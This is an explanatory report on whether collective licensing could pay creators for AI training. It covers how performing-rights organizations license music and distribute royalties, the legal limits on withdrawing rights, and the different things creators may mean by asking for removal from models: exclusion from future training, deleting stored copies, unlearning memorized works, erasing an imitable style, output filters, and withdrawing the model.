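# Collective licensing of AI training and the removal of creators' works and styles from models

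## What is a collective licence, and what do creators want removed from AI models?

Generative AI models produce text, images, music and video after training on large collections of existing works, many of them under copyright. Some writers, musicians and illustrators want payment, and hope to get it through collective licences, under which one organization gives permission for many people's works at once and shares out the fee. Others want AI companies to remove their works, or the ability to imitate their style, from the models. Even if AI companies paid creators roughly as radio stations pay songwriters, some creators may still need removal, depending on what the licence gives and which of several different things they mean by "removal".

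### Collective licences and who can refuse them

A collective management organization, or collecting society, licenses many rightsholders' works together, collects the fees and distributes them. Societies exist because separate deals cost too much. Besen and Kirby (1989) explain in *Compensating Creators of Intellectual Property* that when each use is worth little compared with the cost of enforcement, an owner will not bother to collect fees or stop infringers unless she can share that cost with other owners. A radio station plays hundreds of songs a day, and several songwriters, publishers, performers and labels may hold rights in each one, as Gervais and Finlay (2026) note in *Collective Management*. So songwriters give a society a mandate, and the society sells the station a blanket licence, which is permission to use its whole repertoire for one fee.

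Societies that license the public performance of music go by the name of performing-rights organizations. ASCAP and BMI in the United States, PRS in Britain, GEMA in Germany and STIM in Sweden are examples. Illustrators have societies too, such as Germany's VG Bild-Kunst. Collective licensing of text and images grew out of photocopying: Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, trace the first agreement to Sweden in 1973, between a society and the education ministry. (Both work for IFRRO, the international federation of such societies, and favour collective licensing for AI.)

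For the question of removal, what matters most about a licence is who can say no to it.

A voluntary licence covers only the people who have given the society a mandate, plus the members of foreign societies with which it has agreements. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) notes that small and independent creators often lack the time or knowledge to join, so a developer who buys the licence still cannot be sure they have permission for everything in a dataset.

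An extended collective licence fills that gap. Once a society represents a substantial number of owners in a category, the law extends its licence to the others in that category. Their works are covered unless they opt out, which they can do in most cases. The society must pay non-members on the same terms as members, and it still negotiates the price with the user.

Under a statutory licence (American lawyers usually say "compulsory"), the law itself gives permission, and the owner is paid but cannot refuse. Some statutes fix the rate. In Switzerland, the society ProLitteris negotiates it with users' associations, and a federal commission ratifies the result. Mandatory collective management, which France uses for photocopying, differs from statutory licensing because the society can still refuse a user, although the individual owner cannot act alone.

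### From copies of works to weights

A generative model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives the simple example of 2x + 5, a function with the structure ax + b, where the adjustable numbers are 2 and 5. Changing them to 4 and 7 produces a different output from the same input. A modern model has billions of weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the expected output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats.

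Developers copy works repeatedly as they download files, convert them to other formats, sort them into subsets, move them to fast storage and load them in batches. Whether the finished weights also contain copies is disputed. Google told the Office that no copy of the training data is present in the model. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion take up about 4 gigabytes, while the images used to train it take up about 80,000. This is good evidence that a model doesn't store everything, but it could still store some works, and models do reproduce some of them. In their lawsuit against Anthropic, Universal Music and other publishers listed 500 instances in which a plain request for the lyrics of a popular song produced a nearly identical copy. One image model, given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", generated a near-duplicate of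 a portrait in its training data.

This is memorization, in which a model retains a training work closely enough to reproduce it or a recognizable part of it. The scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, on whom the Office relies, explain that the patterns in a model can range from highly abstract to highly specific. For example, given the first word of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Meta's Llama 3 assigned "green" a probability of 20%, and then assigned each following word more than 90%. Nothing in English grammar makes those words likely, so the pattern in the weights is the sentence itself.

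Meta cited research that put the rate of memorization for one language model at about one percent. The Office did not find this reassuring, because the dataset held over 200 million documents. Larger models memorize more, and duplicates in the data and repeated training on the same example also raise the risk. The chorus of a hit song, which appears on many lyrics sites, is therefore probably more likely to be memorized than a drawing posted once, although unusual examples are also at risk.

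In the US Copyright Office's view, copying a model's weights infringes the copyright in a work only if the model has retained substantial protectable expression from that work. If a model reproduces a songwriter's lyrics, she may therefore be able to claim that copying its weights infringes her copyright. If it does not reproduce them, her claim concerns the copies the developer made before and during training, and that claim may fail if the developer has a defence such as fair use.

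### Six things "removal" can mean

Suppose two creators ask an AI company to remove their work. One is a songwriter with one famous ballad, and the other is an illustrator whose picture books about a fox have a recognizable ink-and-wash look. They could be asking for any of six things.

Creators may only want their work kept out of future training. The songwriter can withhold the ballad from her society's AI licence, and the illustrator can add a line to her website's robots.txt file asking automated crawlers to keep away. But crawlers can ignore that request, and the illustrator doesn't control her publisher's site or the pirate sites. An opt-out also gives no protection against models that already exist, as IT for Change told the U.S. Copyright Office.

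They may want the company to delete its stored copies of the ballad's audio file and lyric sheet and its scans of the fox books. Developers often keep datasets for later projects, so deletion matters, but it does not change a model that has already been trained. American law can treat training and keeping copies separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was open to challenge.

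If a model produces the ballad's words whenever a user types its title, the songwriter wants the memorized passage removed from the weights so that no prompt can bring it back. Deleting files will not satisfy her. The illustrator would ask the same about a book cover that the model can redraw almost line for line. After a successful removal, the model could still discuss the ballad or draw a different fox. The field of machine unlearning attempts this kind of removal. It tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in the training set. When the Office asked for comments in 2023, the Copyright Alliance knew of no technology that could remove entire works at scale.

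An illustrator may object that anyone can type her name and get a new picture in her style. She would then want the model to lose the ability to imitate that style, which researchers attempt through methods called concept erasure. A songwriter might likewise want a model to be unable to write a convincing new song with her phrasing and harmonic habits. Removing memorized works may do little for either of them, because a style is an abstract pattern spread across many works, including other people's imitations.

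An output filter is a much lighter measure that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The company refuses prompts that contain the illustrator's name, and a program blocks any answer that matches the ballad's lyrics. The filter works only on the service that runs it, so anyone who runs the weights without it can still get the lyrics.

Finally, the two creators may want the company to withdraw the whole model and destroy the weights. That would remove the lyrics, the book cover and the style together, but everyone who uses the model for something else would lose it. Withdrawal can also come too late. After Meta released the weights of Llama 3, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models, which would remain even if Meta recalled the original.

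### Works and styles

Copyright covers some of these requests much better than others. It protects expression but not ideas, facts or styles (*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, 2026), so the songwriter owns the ballad's words and melody but not her way of writing ballads. In March 2025, people used OpenAI's image generator to make large numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house. Press coverage cited in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) made the same distinction, saying that imitating the style broke no rule by itself but that training on the films without a licence might have.

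In 2024 the US Copyright Office published a report on digital replicas, or imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. The Office had received "many comments" asking for protection against AI outputs that imitate an artist's style, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. But it advised Congress to leave style out of any new law on replicas, the law firm Schwabe reports.

A collecting society can license only the rights its members hold. If the illustrator has no right in her style, her society cannot license it, and a copyright licence could pay her for every scan of every fox book without addressing the imitation she complained about. The boundary is blurry, though, because copyright can protect a character apart from any single picture of it, so she may have rights in the fox even if she has none in the brushwork. A contract can also go further than copyright does. If a developer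 needs an owner's permission for training, the owner can make limits on imitation a condition of giving it. The U.S. Copyright Office expects the price some owners accept to depend on roughly this kind of control over how their works are used.

### Consent or payment

Legal theory has standard terms for whether someone who wants a thing needs the holder's permission or only has to pay. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) defines an entitlement as the law's decision about which of two conflicting parties should prevail, and describes how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying an "objectively determined value", even if the holder would have asked for more. Both rules can apply to the same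 house. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, but a government using its power of compulsory purchase only has to pay.

Copyright normally works as a property rule, under which others need the owner's consent to use a work. A statutory licence replaces this with a liability rule, under which they can use the work without consent if they pay. An extended collective licence combines the two, since owners can refuse by objecting but are otherwise paid a price that others negotiated. Even a voluntary collecting society moves some way from consent towards payment, because its members no longer decide about each user separately. Schovsbo, in *The Necessity to collectivize copyright*, describes this move towards payment as a basic shift in copyright.

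The usual case for liability rules rests on transaction costs. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that when there are too many owners to bargain with, a liability rule lets whoever values the entitlement more take it and pay damages without negotiating first. AI training, with its millions of owners, seems to fit this case well. Merges (1996), in *Contracting into liability rules*, gives the best-known reason to hesitate. He argues that companies and owners who must trade rights repeatedly have a strong motive to make trading cheaper, provided that users need permission, and so they build institutions such as ASCAP and BMI for songs, or the patent pools of car and aircraft makers. The members set rules for pricing one another's rights, which works much like a liability rule, except that the industry designed it and joining was voluntary. Merges therefore opposed a compulsory licence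 for the multimedia producers of the 1990s.

His argument has met resistance. Mark Lemley replied in *Contracting Around Liability Rules* (2012) that parties can also bargain around a bad liability rule, which weakens the claim that property rules are the safer starting point. An economic study for the European Parliament (2025) found that statutory licensing was better for overall welfare under most of the assumptions it tested.

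A more immediate difficulty for AI is that Merges assumes rights that users cannot ignore, while nobody yet knows whether AI developers in the United States need permission at all. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports that US courts have divided on fair use. A developer who expects to win in court has less reason to help build a collecting society.

The timing of a creator's objection also matters. A songwriter who withdraws her ballad from a radio station can have it off the air the next day, but if she withdraws it from an AI company, its effects may remain in weights that the company continues to use. If nobody can undo the training, she could refuse permission only until training began, and afterwards she has at most a claim to money. Her right has then changed from a property rule to a liability rule, although no legislature decided that it should.

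A licence makes removal unnecessary if its money and terms settle the complaint that removal would have settled. The answer can differ for each creator and each of the six requests. A songwriter who joined willingly and receives royalties may not care whether the company still stores her lyric sheet, in which case deleting it is unnecessary. An illustrator who refused the licence receives nothing under it, so it cannot settle any of her complaints.

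Removal and licensing are complementary if each works better with the other in place. If creators can leave a collective licence, and leaving has some effect on the model, they can hold out for better terms and risk less by joining. A collecting society's ownership records would help a developer find the works it has to remove. The two may be complementary for only some removal requests. For example, a licence might depend on reliable exclusion from future training but never require anyone to withdraw a model.

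## How do performing-rights organizations identify uses and divide the money?

Since 1897, American copyright law has given the owner of a musical composition the exclusive right to perform it in public for profit. Composers could not monitor every theatre and dance hall, so in 1914 Victor Herbert and a few others founded ASCAP to license their music jointly and catch those who didn't pay. Broadcasters set up a competitor, BMI, in 1939. By the late 1970s ASCAP had about three million compositions and BMI about one million, together nearly all the copyrighted music in the country. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this history in *BMI v. CBS* (1979), a case that could have ended this joint licensing.

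### Why the blanket licence was not automatically illegal

The television network CBS had taken blanket licences from both societies since the late 1940s. It sued them, arguing that songwriters who ought to compete on price had joined together to set one. It also complained that it paid the same fee however little music its programmes contained, and it wanted ASCAP to offer compositions at standard rates per use. The trial court dismissed the case after an eight-week trial, but the appeals court held that the blanket licence was price-fixing and illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn it without considering whether it has any benefits.

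The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, mainly because ASCAP sold something that no songwriter could sell alone. A station with a blanket licence can immediately play any of millions of songs without negotiating or risking a lawsuit from ASCAP's members. The Court considered this to some extent a different product, with the individual songs as its raw material, and whoever sells such a product has to set a price for it. The songwriters had also kept the right to license their songs individually. CBS had never tried to make them compete for its business, though the trial court had found nothing to stop it from approaching them.

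The Court left open whether blanket licences were lawful. It sent the case back for any remaining claims, including an assessment under the "rule of reason", which weighs a practice's actual effects on competition, and warned that the licence might not survive. It also said that a television network may need a blanket licence much less than a radio station or nightclub does. Large AI developers resemble the networks in that they are few and can afford to negotiate. But they train on far more works, by far more owners, than a network ever broadcast, so the case for pooling rights is probably stronger for them than it was for CBS.

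### How societies and users arrive at a fee

A blanket fee is usually a flat sum or a percentage of the user's revenue, and does not depend directly on which songs the user plays or how many. Most American commercial radio stations bargain through a joint committee. Radio Ink's *ASCAP Posts Record Results For 2025 After RMLC Settlement* reports that this committee and BMI agreed on rates of 2.14% of revenue for 2022, up from 1.78%, and 2.20% from 2026 through 2029. At 2.20%, a station with $1 million in annual revenue owes BMI $22,000 a year before any deductions.

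A court can set the fee when some of these negotiations fail. The US government sued ASCAP and BMI in 1941, and each settled by accepting a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. ASCAP's decree, as amended in 1950, required it to license its whole repertoire to anyone who applied in writing, and to offer a fee per programme that gave users a genuine alternative to the blanket fee. If ASCAP and a user could not agree within 60 days, the user could ask a federal court, known in this role as a rate court, to set a reasonable fee. ASCAP then had to prove that its proposed fee was reasonable. According to ASCAP's annual report for 2001, rate cases had taken years, and a new version of the decree was meant to shorten them.

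A songwriter who joins ASCAP therefore gives up more control than the word "voluntary" suggests. ASCAP cannot turn away a radio station that she dislikes if the station will pay a reasonable fee, and a judge may decide what is reasonable. (What she can hold back from the licence is a separate matter.)

The decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI. SESAC and GMR, two smaller American societies, bargain without them, which some users resent. In a letter to Congress, the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) summarized more than 5,000 comments on performing-rights organizations. Broadcasters complained that they now need four licences, at a higher total cost, to play the same songs that three used to cover. ASCAP answered that users now pay the true market value of some of those rights. The federal Copyright Royalty Judges set the price for a few users. Radio & Television Business Report's *Cost-of-Living Rate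 Hikes Come To College Radio* (2026) reports that the judges adjusted what many college stations must pay for SESAC's and GMR's music in 2027.

### Identifying the song

After a society collects the fees, it has to find out whose music people played. The songwriter with one famous ballad, or her publisher, registers it with her society, listing the title, the writers and publishers, and each one's share. Three international codes help prevent mix-ups. An ISWC identifies the composition, an ISRC identifies one recording, and an IPI number identifies a writer, publisher or other interested party. The ballad should have a single ISWC, while her own recording, a live version and another singer's cover each have a different ISRC.

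The two kinds of code cause trouble because streaming services log recordings, while performing-rights organizations pay for compositions. The services' trade association, DiMA, told the U.S. Copyright Office that its members report billions of performances a year, with details of every track but often no publishing information. The performing-rights organization then has to work out which composition each recording contains. According to the British society PRS for Music's *Performing Right Society Limited Distribution Rules* (valid as of January 2019), its computers compare codes, titles, names and production details, and a team then matches the rest by hand if enough money is at stake.

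After more than a century of collective licensing, American users still cannot look up every song's owners in one dependable place. Users and societies have argued for years about who should keep the master list. ASCAP and BMI built a joint database called Songview, and in September 2025 SESAC and GMR agreed to add their data. Commenters to the U.S. Copyright Office praised Songview, but some users pointed out that it had no ISRCs, that some ownership shares were missing or wrong, and that it carried a disclaimer against relying on it.

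### Counting performances

PRS for Music prefers to count uses by census, in which it pays for every performance. If a census would cost too much, it takes a sample of performances. If a sample would also cost too much, it uses data from a similar kind of music use, a method it calls analogy. Other societies call the borrowed data a proxy.

A census works best where a computer already keeps a log, as on a streaming service. Television producers supply cue sheets, which list the music in each programme. For radio, according to ASCAP's comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, the society once employed people to listen to broadcasts and write down the songs. Companies now monitor thousands of stations by audio fingerprinting, in which a computer reduces a stretch of sound to a compact pattern and looks for a match in a library of known recordings. Fingerprinting identifies a recording even if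 the station's log is wrong, but it is less useful for live performances that match no recording in the library.

When logs are missing, music use can be estimated from samples. The TVMLC, a committee that negotiates music licences for American local television stations, uses a sample to estimate each society's share of the music on air. It picks about 200 stations at random, two weeks for each station and four days in each week, for a total of about 1,600 station-days. It then multiplies minutes of music by the number of viewers, so one minute heard by ten people counts as ten. When a programme has no cue sheet, the committee uses proxy data instead.

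Live performances are harder to identify. BMI asks for setlists from the performers at the 300 highest-earning tours and festivals each quarter, and lets other musicians report their own concerts online. PRS received more than 231,000 setlists in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The UK's PRS for Music paid out $1.41B to songwriters*. SESAC receives about 17,000 a year.

Bars, shops and gyms that play background music usually don't report what they play. BMI told the U.S. Copyright Office that many of them like the blanket licence because they pay a small flat fee and keep no records. BMI divides their fees using data from its other licensees. A complete count would be possible in principle, but PRS for Music points out that perfect accuracy can cost more than the fee, leaving nothing to pay out. ASCAP said on an early version of its website that it made a complete count only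 in media where the cost was a low enough percentage of the revenue.

### Turning counts into payments

A blanket licence does not set a price for each play, so the society works one out afterwards. It sorts its income into pools, such as the fees from one television channel or from live music in pubs and hotels, and gives points, or credits, to every use in the pool. For broadcasts, PRS for Music gives one point per minute, so a song lasting three and a half minutes gets 3.5 points. In a disco, each performance may count as one point. The society deducts its costs from the pool and divides the remainder by the total number of points to get the value of one point.

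Suppose a society collects $1,000,000 in fees and keeps 10% for costs, leaving $900,000. If the songs in the pool have 3,000,000 credits in total, each credit is worth $0.30, and a ballad with 2,000 credits earns $600. Under PRS's rules, the publisher can take at most half of that when a member wrote the song, so the songwriter receives at least $300. If she wrote the words, a friend wrote the tune, and they agreed on equal shares, they each get at least $150.

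The ballad's income depends on other songs' credits as well as its own. If other songs bring the total to 4,000,000 credits while the fees stay the same, the value of each credit falls to $0.225 and the ballad earns $450 for the same 2,000 credits. A large amount of new music can therefore reduce a songwriter's royalties even if her songs get as many plays as before.

Societies can also give some uses more credit than others. PRS for Music mostly ignores genre, instrumentation and purpose, under a principle it calls "music is music". Its main exception is the time of day, because a song at breakfast reaches more radio listeners than the same song at 3 a.m. ASCAP (2025) told the Copyright Office that a board of 12 writers and 12 publishers, elected by its members, makes its distribution rules. The people who decide what a credit is worth are therefore either paid under those rules or answer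 to members who are.

A registered song earns nothing until somebody uses it. This is a useful protection, because paying by the number of works in a catalogue would reward anyone who could produce songs in bulk. BMI complained to the U.S. Copyright Office about a newer society, Pro Music Rights, which claimed 7.4% of the market based on an estimated two million works, including some purportedly generated by AI. Pro Music Rights did not reply to the criticism. By comparison, GMR, one of the four major American societies, has only about 100,000 works.

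The 10% in the example is realistic. ASCAP took in $1.945 billion in 2025, spent about 10% of it on overheads and had $1.759 billion to distribute, according to Music Week's *ASCAP revenue collections up 6% in 2025*. The German society GEMA took in €1.34 billion, with a cost ratio of 14.1%. PRS's ratio was 8% of net revenues of more than £1.24 billion, though PRS for Music's *Strategic Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* leaves donations and subsidies out of that figure. These ratios don't measure efficiency alone, because a society that licenses many small pubs has to do more work per pound than one that deals mainly with streaming services.

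RadioToday's *PRS payouts rise as more music earns royalties* (2026) reports that PRS distributed £1.07 billion in 2025 and paid on 7.8 million works, an average of about £137 a work. The 4,541 writers who earned royalties for the first time shared £1.96 million, or about £430 each.

### How samples miss small songs

Suppose a society samples 1% of radio plays at random and counts each sampled play as 100. A hit with 5,000 plays will appear in the sample about 50 times. Its estimated total will typically be about 14% too high or too low by chance, an error its writers can tolerate.

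A song with 50 plays, by contrast, has about a 60% chance of earning nothing, because there is a 99% chance that the sample will miss any given play, and 0.99^50 is about 0.6. There is a 31% chance that the sample catches exactly one play, in which case the society pays for 100 plays, twice the true number. In the remaining 9% of cases, it pays for 200 or more. At one credit per play and $0.30 per credit, the songwriter should earn $15, but she will probably get nothing and otherwise will get $30 or more.

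These errors cancel out on average, so the sample does not favour hits in the long run. But a songwriter with one minor song and one year of airplay may still be paid too little or too much. Samples often cover whole days rather than scattered plays, which makes the likely error larger for her. If a station played her song only during one week, and the society sampled none of those days, it would miss all 50 plays. Better technology has reduced the problem on radio. In 1994, American Songwriter reported that ASCAP planned to more than double its radio survey within months by adding station logs and electronic monitoring.

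### Unmatched royalties

To pay for a logged use, a society must also know who wrote the song. The best recent figures on matching come from the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which collects a different royalty, paid under a statutory licence for copying compositions to stream or download them in the United States. By early 2026, the MLC had data on more than 53 million musical works (The MLC, 2026). But its *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) reports that it could match only about 84% of the royalties for November 2025 to songs in its database. Streaming services had reported the other 16% for recordings that people played, but the MLC did not yet know which registered songs those recordings contained. It can keep looking for matches after the first distribution, so the share that stays unmatched should be smaller.

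Performing-rights organizations have rules for paying royalties on unregistered songs. If an unregistered song is performed and PRS for Music can identify the writers, it pays them their half of the royalties. If a British publisher may have an interest in the song, PRS holds the other half for three years, then pays it to the writers if no publisher has come forward. People who think they missed a payment also have three years to claim it. For online royalties, PRS pays the writers and publishers it has identified without holding anything back.

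If one of a song's two writers is a PRS member and the other has no society and no PRS publisher, PRS generally does not pay the second writer. In most of its pools, it puts that writer's share into a special account and divides it among everyone else in the pool. PRS can defend this because it has no mandate from the second writer, but members still collect money that a non-member's work helped to earn. The organization running a voluntary AI licence would have to decide whether to do the same if it based payments on a dataset containing both members' and non-members' works.

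### Do proxies favour the famous?

The sharpest complaints concern money from bars and small venues. NIVA, which represents independent venues, told the U.S. Copyright Office that using radio and streaming data as a proxy for what venues play favours commercially successful songwriters, because their songs make up much of that data. It cited its own unpublished study, which found that performers at small venues had written 94% of the songs they played. Another group estimated that 45% to 60% of local musicians belong to no performing-rights organization. If a bar hosts such musicians every night, most of its licence fee goes to people whose songs were not played there.

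None of the societies that responded accepted that its data-gathering puts lesser-known writers at a disadvantage. ASCAP called its distribution policy "objective and agnostic". BMI said that tracking every live performance would cost more than the extra royalties it produced, and that fees from such businesses are a small part of its revenue. Music publishers added that songwriters bear the administrative costs, so they and their societies should decide how much tracking is worthwhile. The societies also pointed to their setlist portals. Richard Paul, an independent songwriter, confirmed that he was paid after submitting setlists but complained that ASCAP did not pass them on to BMI for his co-writers. A group representing talent agents and managers had heard that the process was too cumbersome for what it paid.

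The Office summarized this dispute without taking a side. The critics seem right about bars with live original music, where radio data is a poor guide to what people hear. For a gym that plays chart hits all day, the same data may be quite accurate. The societies' argument about cost is also sound, but the error could still be large even if cost is the reason it persists. The error won't average out as gaps in a random sample would, because a song that never gets on the radio earns nothing from a radio-based proxy, however often a local band plays it. Self-reporting helps only songwriters who know about it and take the trouble to do it.

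### Counting uses without measuring influence

All these methods count observable events, such as a broadcast, a stream or a song in a setlist, and match each one to a work whose owners the society knows. When a radio station plays the ballad, PRS credits the people with a registered interest in it. It pays nothing to the songwriters whose records taught her to write a chorus, because nobody performed their songs.

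When one work openly contains another, PRS for Music divides the royalties by a negotiated split or a fixed rule, without measuring how much the newer work draws on the older. Someone who arranges a song that is still in copyright usually receives nothing unless all the interested parties agree, and then gets at most a sixth. An authorized translator of the lyrics also gets a sixth, regardless of the translation's quality. If a track samples an older recording, PRS divides the royalties as the parties have registered them, whether a two-second sample is the whole reason people like the song or hardly matters to them.

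A collecting society could use the same methods when an AI model reproduces the ballad's lyrics, because a computer can recognize the text and add a credit, much as it would for a radio play. But when the model writes a new song after training on the ballad and millions of others, a log of its outputs lists only the new song. The society would then have to estimate which works influenced it or fall back on a proxy such as radio play. The proxy would be cheap and familiar, but a songwriter whose unusual work had shaped the model's output without reaching the radio would receive nothing.

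## What can a songwriter withhold from a collective licence?

A songwriter who joins ASCAP cannot keep her ballad off a particular radio station, but she can leave the society. In Europe, she can also withdraw some kinds of rights while her society manages the rest. If a political campaign plays her song at rallies, she can have it removed from the campaign's licence. Blanket licences do not cover film soundtracks or musicals, so producers must get permission from her or her publisher. But once she has released a recording of the ballad in the United States, she cannot stop other singers from recording it.

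### Leaving the society

Members of STIM, the Swedish society, sign a one-year contract that renews each year unless either side ends it at least six months before the year is over. A songwriter who joined on 1 January and wants to leave on 31 December must give notice by 1 July. If she gives notice a day late, she stays a member for nearly 18 more months.

EU law allows a delay of this kind. *Collective Management Organisations*, the part of Directive 2014/26 on members' rights, limits the notice period to six months but lets a society postpone the exit to the end of its financial year. The member keeps her claim to money for uses before she left and to money due under licences the society had already granted. The latter claim implies that some licences can still cover her songs after she leaves.

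Few songwriters can realistically leave their collecting society, because someone with one famous ballad would have to find another society or personally license every bar and broadcaster.

### Taking back some rights and not others

Under the directive, a member can choose which rights, categories of rights or types of works to withdraw, and for which countries. A society also needs her documented consent for each right or category she hands over. The directive does not mention single songs or single users, so it doesn't clearly entitle her to pull the ballad and leave her other songs in.

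Collecting societies used to have more power to insist that songwriters hand over all their rights or not join. In December 1996 the members of the French electronic duo Daft Punk applied to join SACEM, the French society, but wanted to keep two categories of rights. These were the use of their music on carriers that combine sound and images, and any right that might arise from future technology or legislation, for which they later gave the internet, DVDs and karaoke as examples. SACEM rejected them because its rules required anyone who held back a category to prove that another society managed it. The European Commission's *Banghalter & Homem Christo v SACEM* (2002) describes the dispute that followed.

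SACEM accused the duo of skimming. It argued that if authors give a society only the rights that are difficult and expensive to collect, managing everyone's rights costs more. It added that authors on their own are too weak to get acceptable terms from record companies. The duo's lawyer replied that SACEM was a poor protector. He cited lawsuits over television channels that had used music in trailers without asking, and said SACEM had backed the channels against the authors. SACEM had also collected 1.2 million francs for the duo's concert performances and kept it in its own accounts because they weren't members.

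In 2000 SACEM changed its rules so that its board could let authors manage some rights individually if they gave reasons. The Commission rejected the duo's complaint in 2002. The 2014 directive went further by forbidding societies to make the withdrawal of rights conditional on moving them to another society.

SACEM's point about costs has some merit, and those costs probably explain why societies that allow withdrawal also limit it. SACD, a French society for dramatic and audiovisual authors, began letting members withdraw whole categories of works in 2006. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition regulator, an author could withdraw a given category at most three times in a lifetime.

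Daft Punk's second category is more relevant to AI. A songwriter who in 1996 reserved all rights arising from future technology would have a good argument that her society could not license AI training on her songs today.

### Licensing a user directly

ASCAP holds its members' rights non-exclusively, and BMI's consent decree also provides for direct licences. A songwriter can therefore remain a member and still make her own deal with a user, at a different price or with conditions attached. She can't veto the use, because a user who dislikes her terms can play the song under the blanket licence.

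A direct deal also makes the user pay for the same song twice, once to the songwriter and once to the society, unless the society's fee falls.

This problem came before the rate courts in two disputes with DMX, which supplied background music to shops, restaurants and hotels. DMX used about 150,000 compositions a year from more than 14,000 publishers. In June 2005 it asked ASCAP and BMI for blanket licences with lower fees to account for any music it licensed directly. In 2006, partly to spend less on blanket licences, it began to license music directly from publishers, and by late 2010 it had 850 such licences. Each publisher received a share of a royalty pool of $25 a year for every location DMX served, in proportion to how often DMX played its music. DMX could not agree on a blanket fee with either society, so ASCAP applied to its rate court in 2006 and BMI to its own in 2008.

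ASCAP first proposed a flat fee with no reduction, based on about $41 a location, which it had derived from its agreement with DMX's larger rival Muzak. Its alternative included a fixed credit that would not have grown as DMX signed more publishers. The rate court preferred DMX's formula, and the federal appeals court for New York upheld it in the Second Circuit's *BMI v. DMX, ASCAP v. THP Capstar* (2012):

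Annual fee per location = $13.74 − ($10.74 × the share of ASCAP plays that DMX had licensed directly)

The $10.74 is the price of the music itself. DMX took its $25 pool, subtracted the 10% that paid for copying the songs, and multiplied the remaining $22.50 by ASCAP's share of plays, about 48%. The other $3 is a floor fee for ASCAP's expenses. With no direct licences, DMX would pay $13.74 a location. If it licensed half of the ASCAP plays directly, it would pay $8.37, and if it licensed all of them, it would still owe the $3. BMI had asked for $41.81 and got $18.91, with a floor of $8.66.

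In these rulings, the courts took the direct deals as evidence of what the music was worth, so the price that 850 licensors had accepted helped set the price for everyone else in the repertoire, including songwriters who had never dealt with DMX. The resulting price was about a third of what ASCAP wanted. The $25 pool alone may not have been enough to attract a major publisher. To sign Sony, DMX also offered a $2.4 million advance on royalties and a $300,000 administrative payment.

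Most of DMX's competitors instead took flat-fee licences from BMI, as Muzak had done in 2004, according to the US Department of Justice. In Britain, PRS had agreed on a comparable adjustment with concert promoters and venues before the Copyright Tribunal's *PRS decision* (2018). When an act licenses its own songs directly, PRS reduces the concert's fee by the amount it would have paid out for those performances.

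### Why publishers could not withhold only digital rights

Around 2010, some large publishers believed that ASCAP was getting too little money from new services such as Pandora, an internet radio company. They wanted to negotiate with those services themselves while ASCAP went on licensing everyone else. EMI threatened to leave ASCAP altogether unless it allowed this. ASCAP changed its rules, and EMI withdrew its "new media" rights in May 2011. Sony followed in January 2013 and Universal in July 2013.

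Pandora signed direct licences with all three, but it also asked the rate court to rule that the withdrawals had not reduced what ASCAP must license to it. The dispute was over the meaning of "repertory". ASCAP must license its whole repertory, which its consent decree defines as the works that it has the right to license at the time. The publishers applied this definition to each user separately. They argued that their songs were no longer in the repertory for Pandora, because ASCAP had lost the right to license those songs to it.

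The rate court disagreed in 2013, and so did the Second Circuit in *Pandora Media, Inc. v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2015). Both held that the decree defines the repertory by work, not by customer, so a song that ASCAP can license to a bar is also available to Pandora. The publishers objected that this overrode their exclusive rights under copyright law. The Second Circuit answered that using ASCAP was voluntary, and that a publisher could still refuse any customer if it kept its songs out of ASCAP entirely.

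The US Department of Justice (2015) had supported Pandora on this point while conducting a wider review of the decrees. According to Jones Day (2018), a law firm, that review ended in August 2016 with no changes and no answer on partial withdrawal.

There is a fair case for the result. Publishers who could withdraw selectively would use ASCAP for small customers who are expensive to serve, and their own market power against large ones. SACEM had called a similar practice skimming. Selective withdrawal would also have left Pandora unsure, partway through a licence, which songs it covered. But the publishers lost control over price as well as access. ASCAP had asked for a rate that rose to 3% of Pandora's revenue by 2014, and the court set 1.85% for all five years. On annual revenue of $100 million, the difference between 3% and 1.85% is $1.15 million.

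A European songwriter can do roughly what these publishers attempted if she withdraws a category of rights, rather than withholding her rights from particular companies. In the United States, an ASCAP member must either license everyone or leave ASCAP.

### Objecting to a political campaign

A songwriter may accept the fee but object to her song being played at a particular politician's rally. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright and Uses of Music by Political Campaigns* (2024) explains that the licences the American societies ASCAP and BMI sell to arenas and hotels usually exclude campaign events. Campaigns buy a separate licence, and songwriters can opt out of it.

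BMI's licence for political campaigns covers more than 25 million works wherever the campaign holds its events. If a songwriter or publisher objects to a campaign's use of a song, BMI can remove the song from that campaign's licence, according to BMI's *Music Licensing for Political Entities or Organizations*. None of BMI's other licences has such a clause, according to *Court Enjoins Use of Song at Campaign Events in Hayes v. Trump*, an article by the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman.

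The lawsuit in that title concerned "Hold On, I'm Comin'", a 1966 soul hit by Isaac Hayes and David Porter. Donald Trump's campaign had played it at events since 2020 and bought a BMI campaign licence in November 2022. On 6 June 2024, BMI emailed the campaign to say that one of the songwriters objected and that the song was excluded from the licence immediately. The campaign kept playing it. Hayes's estate and its company sued in August and asked the court to prohibit further use.

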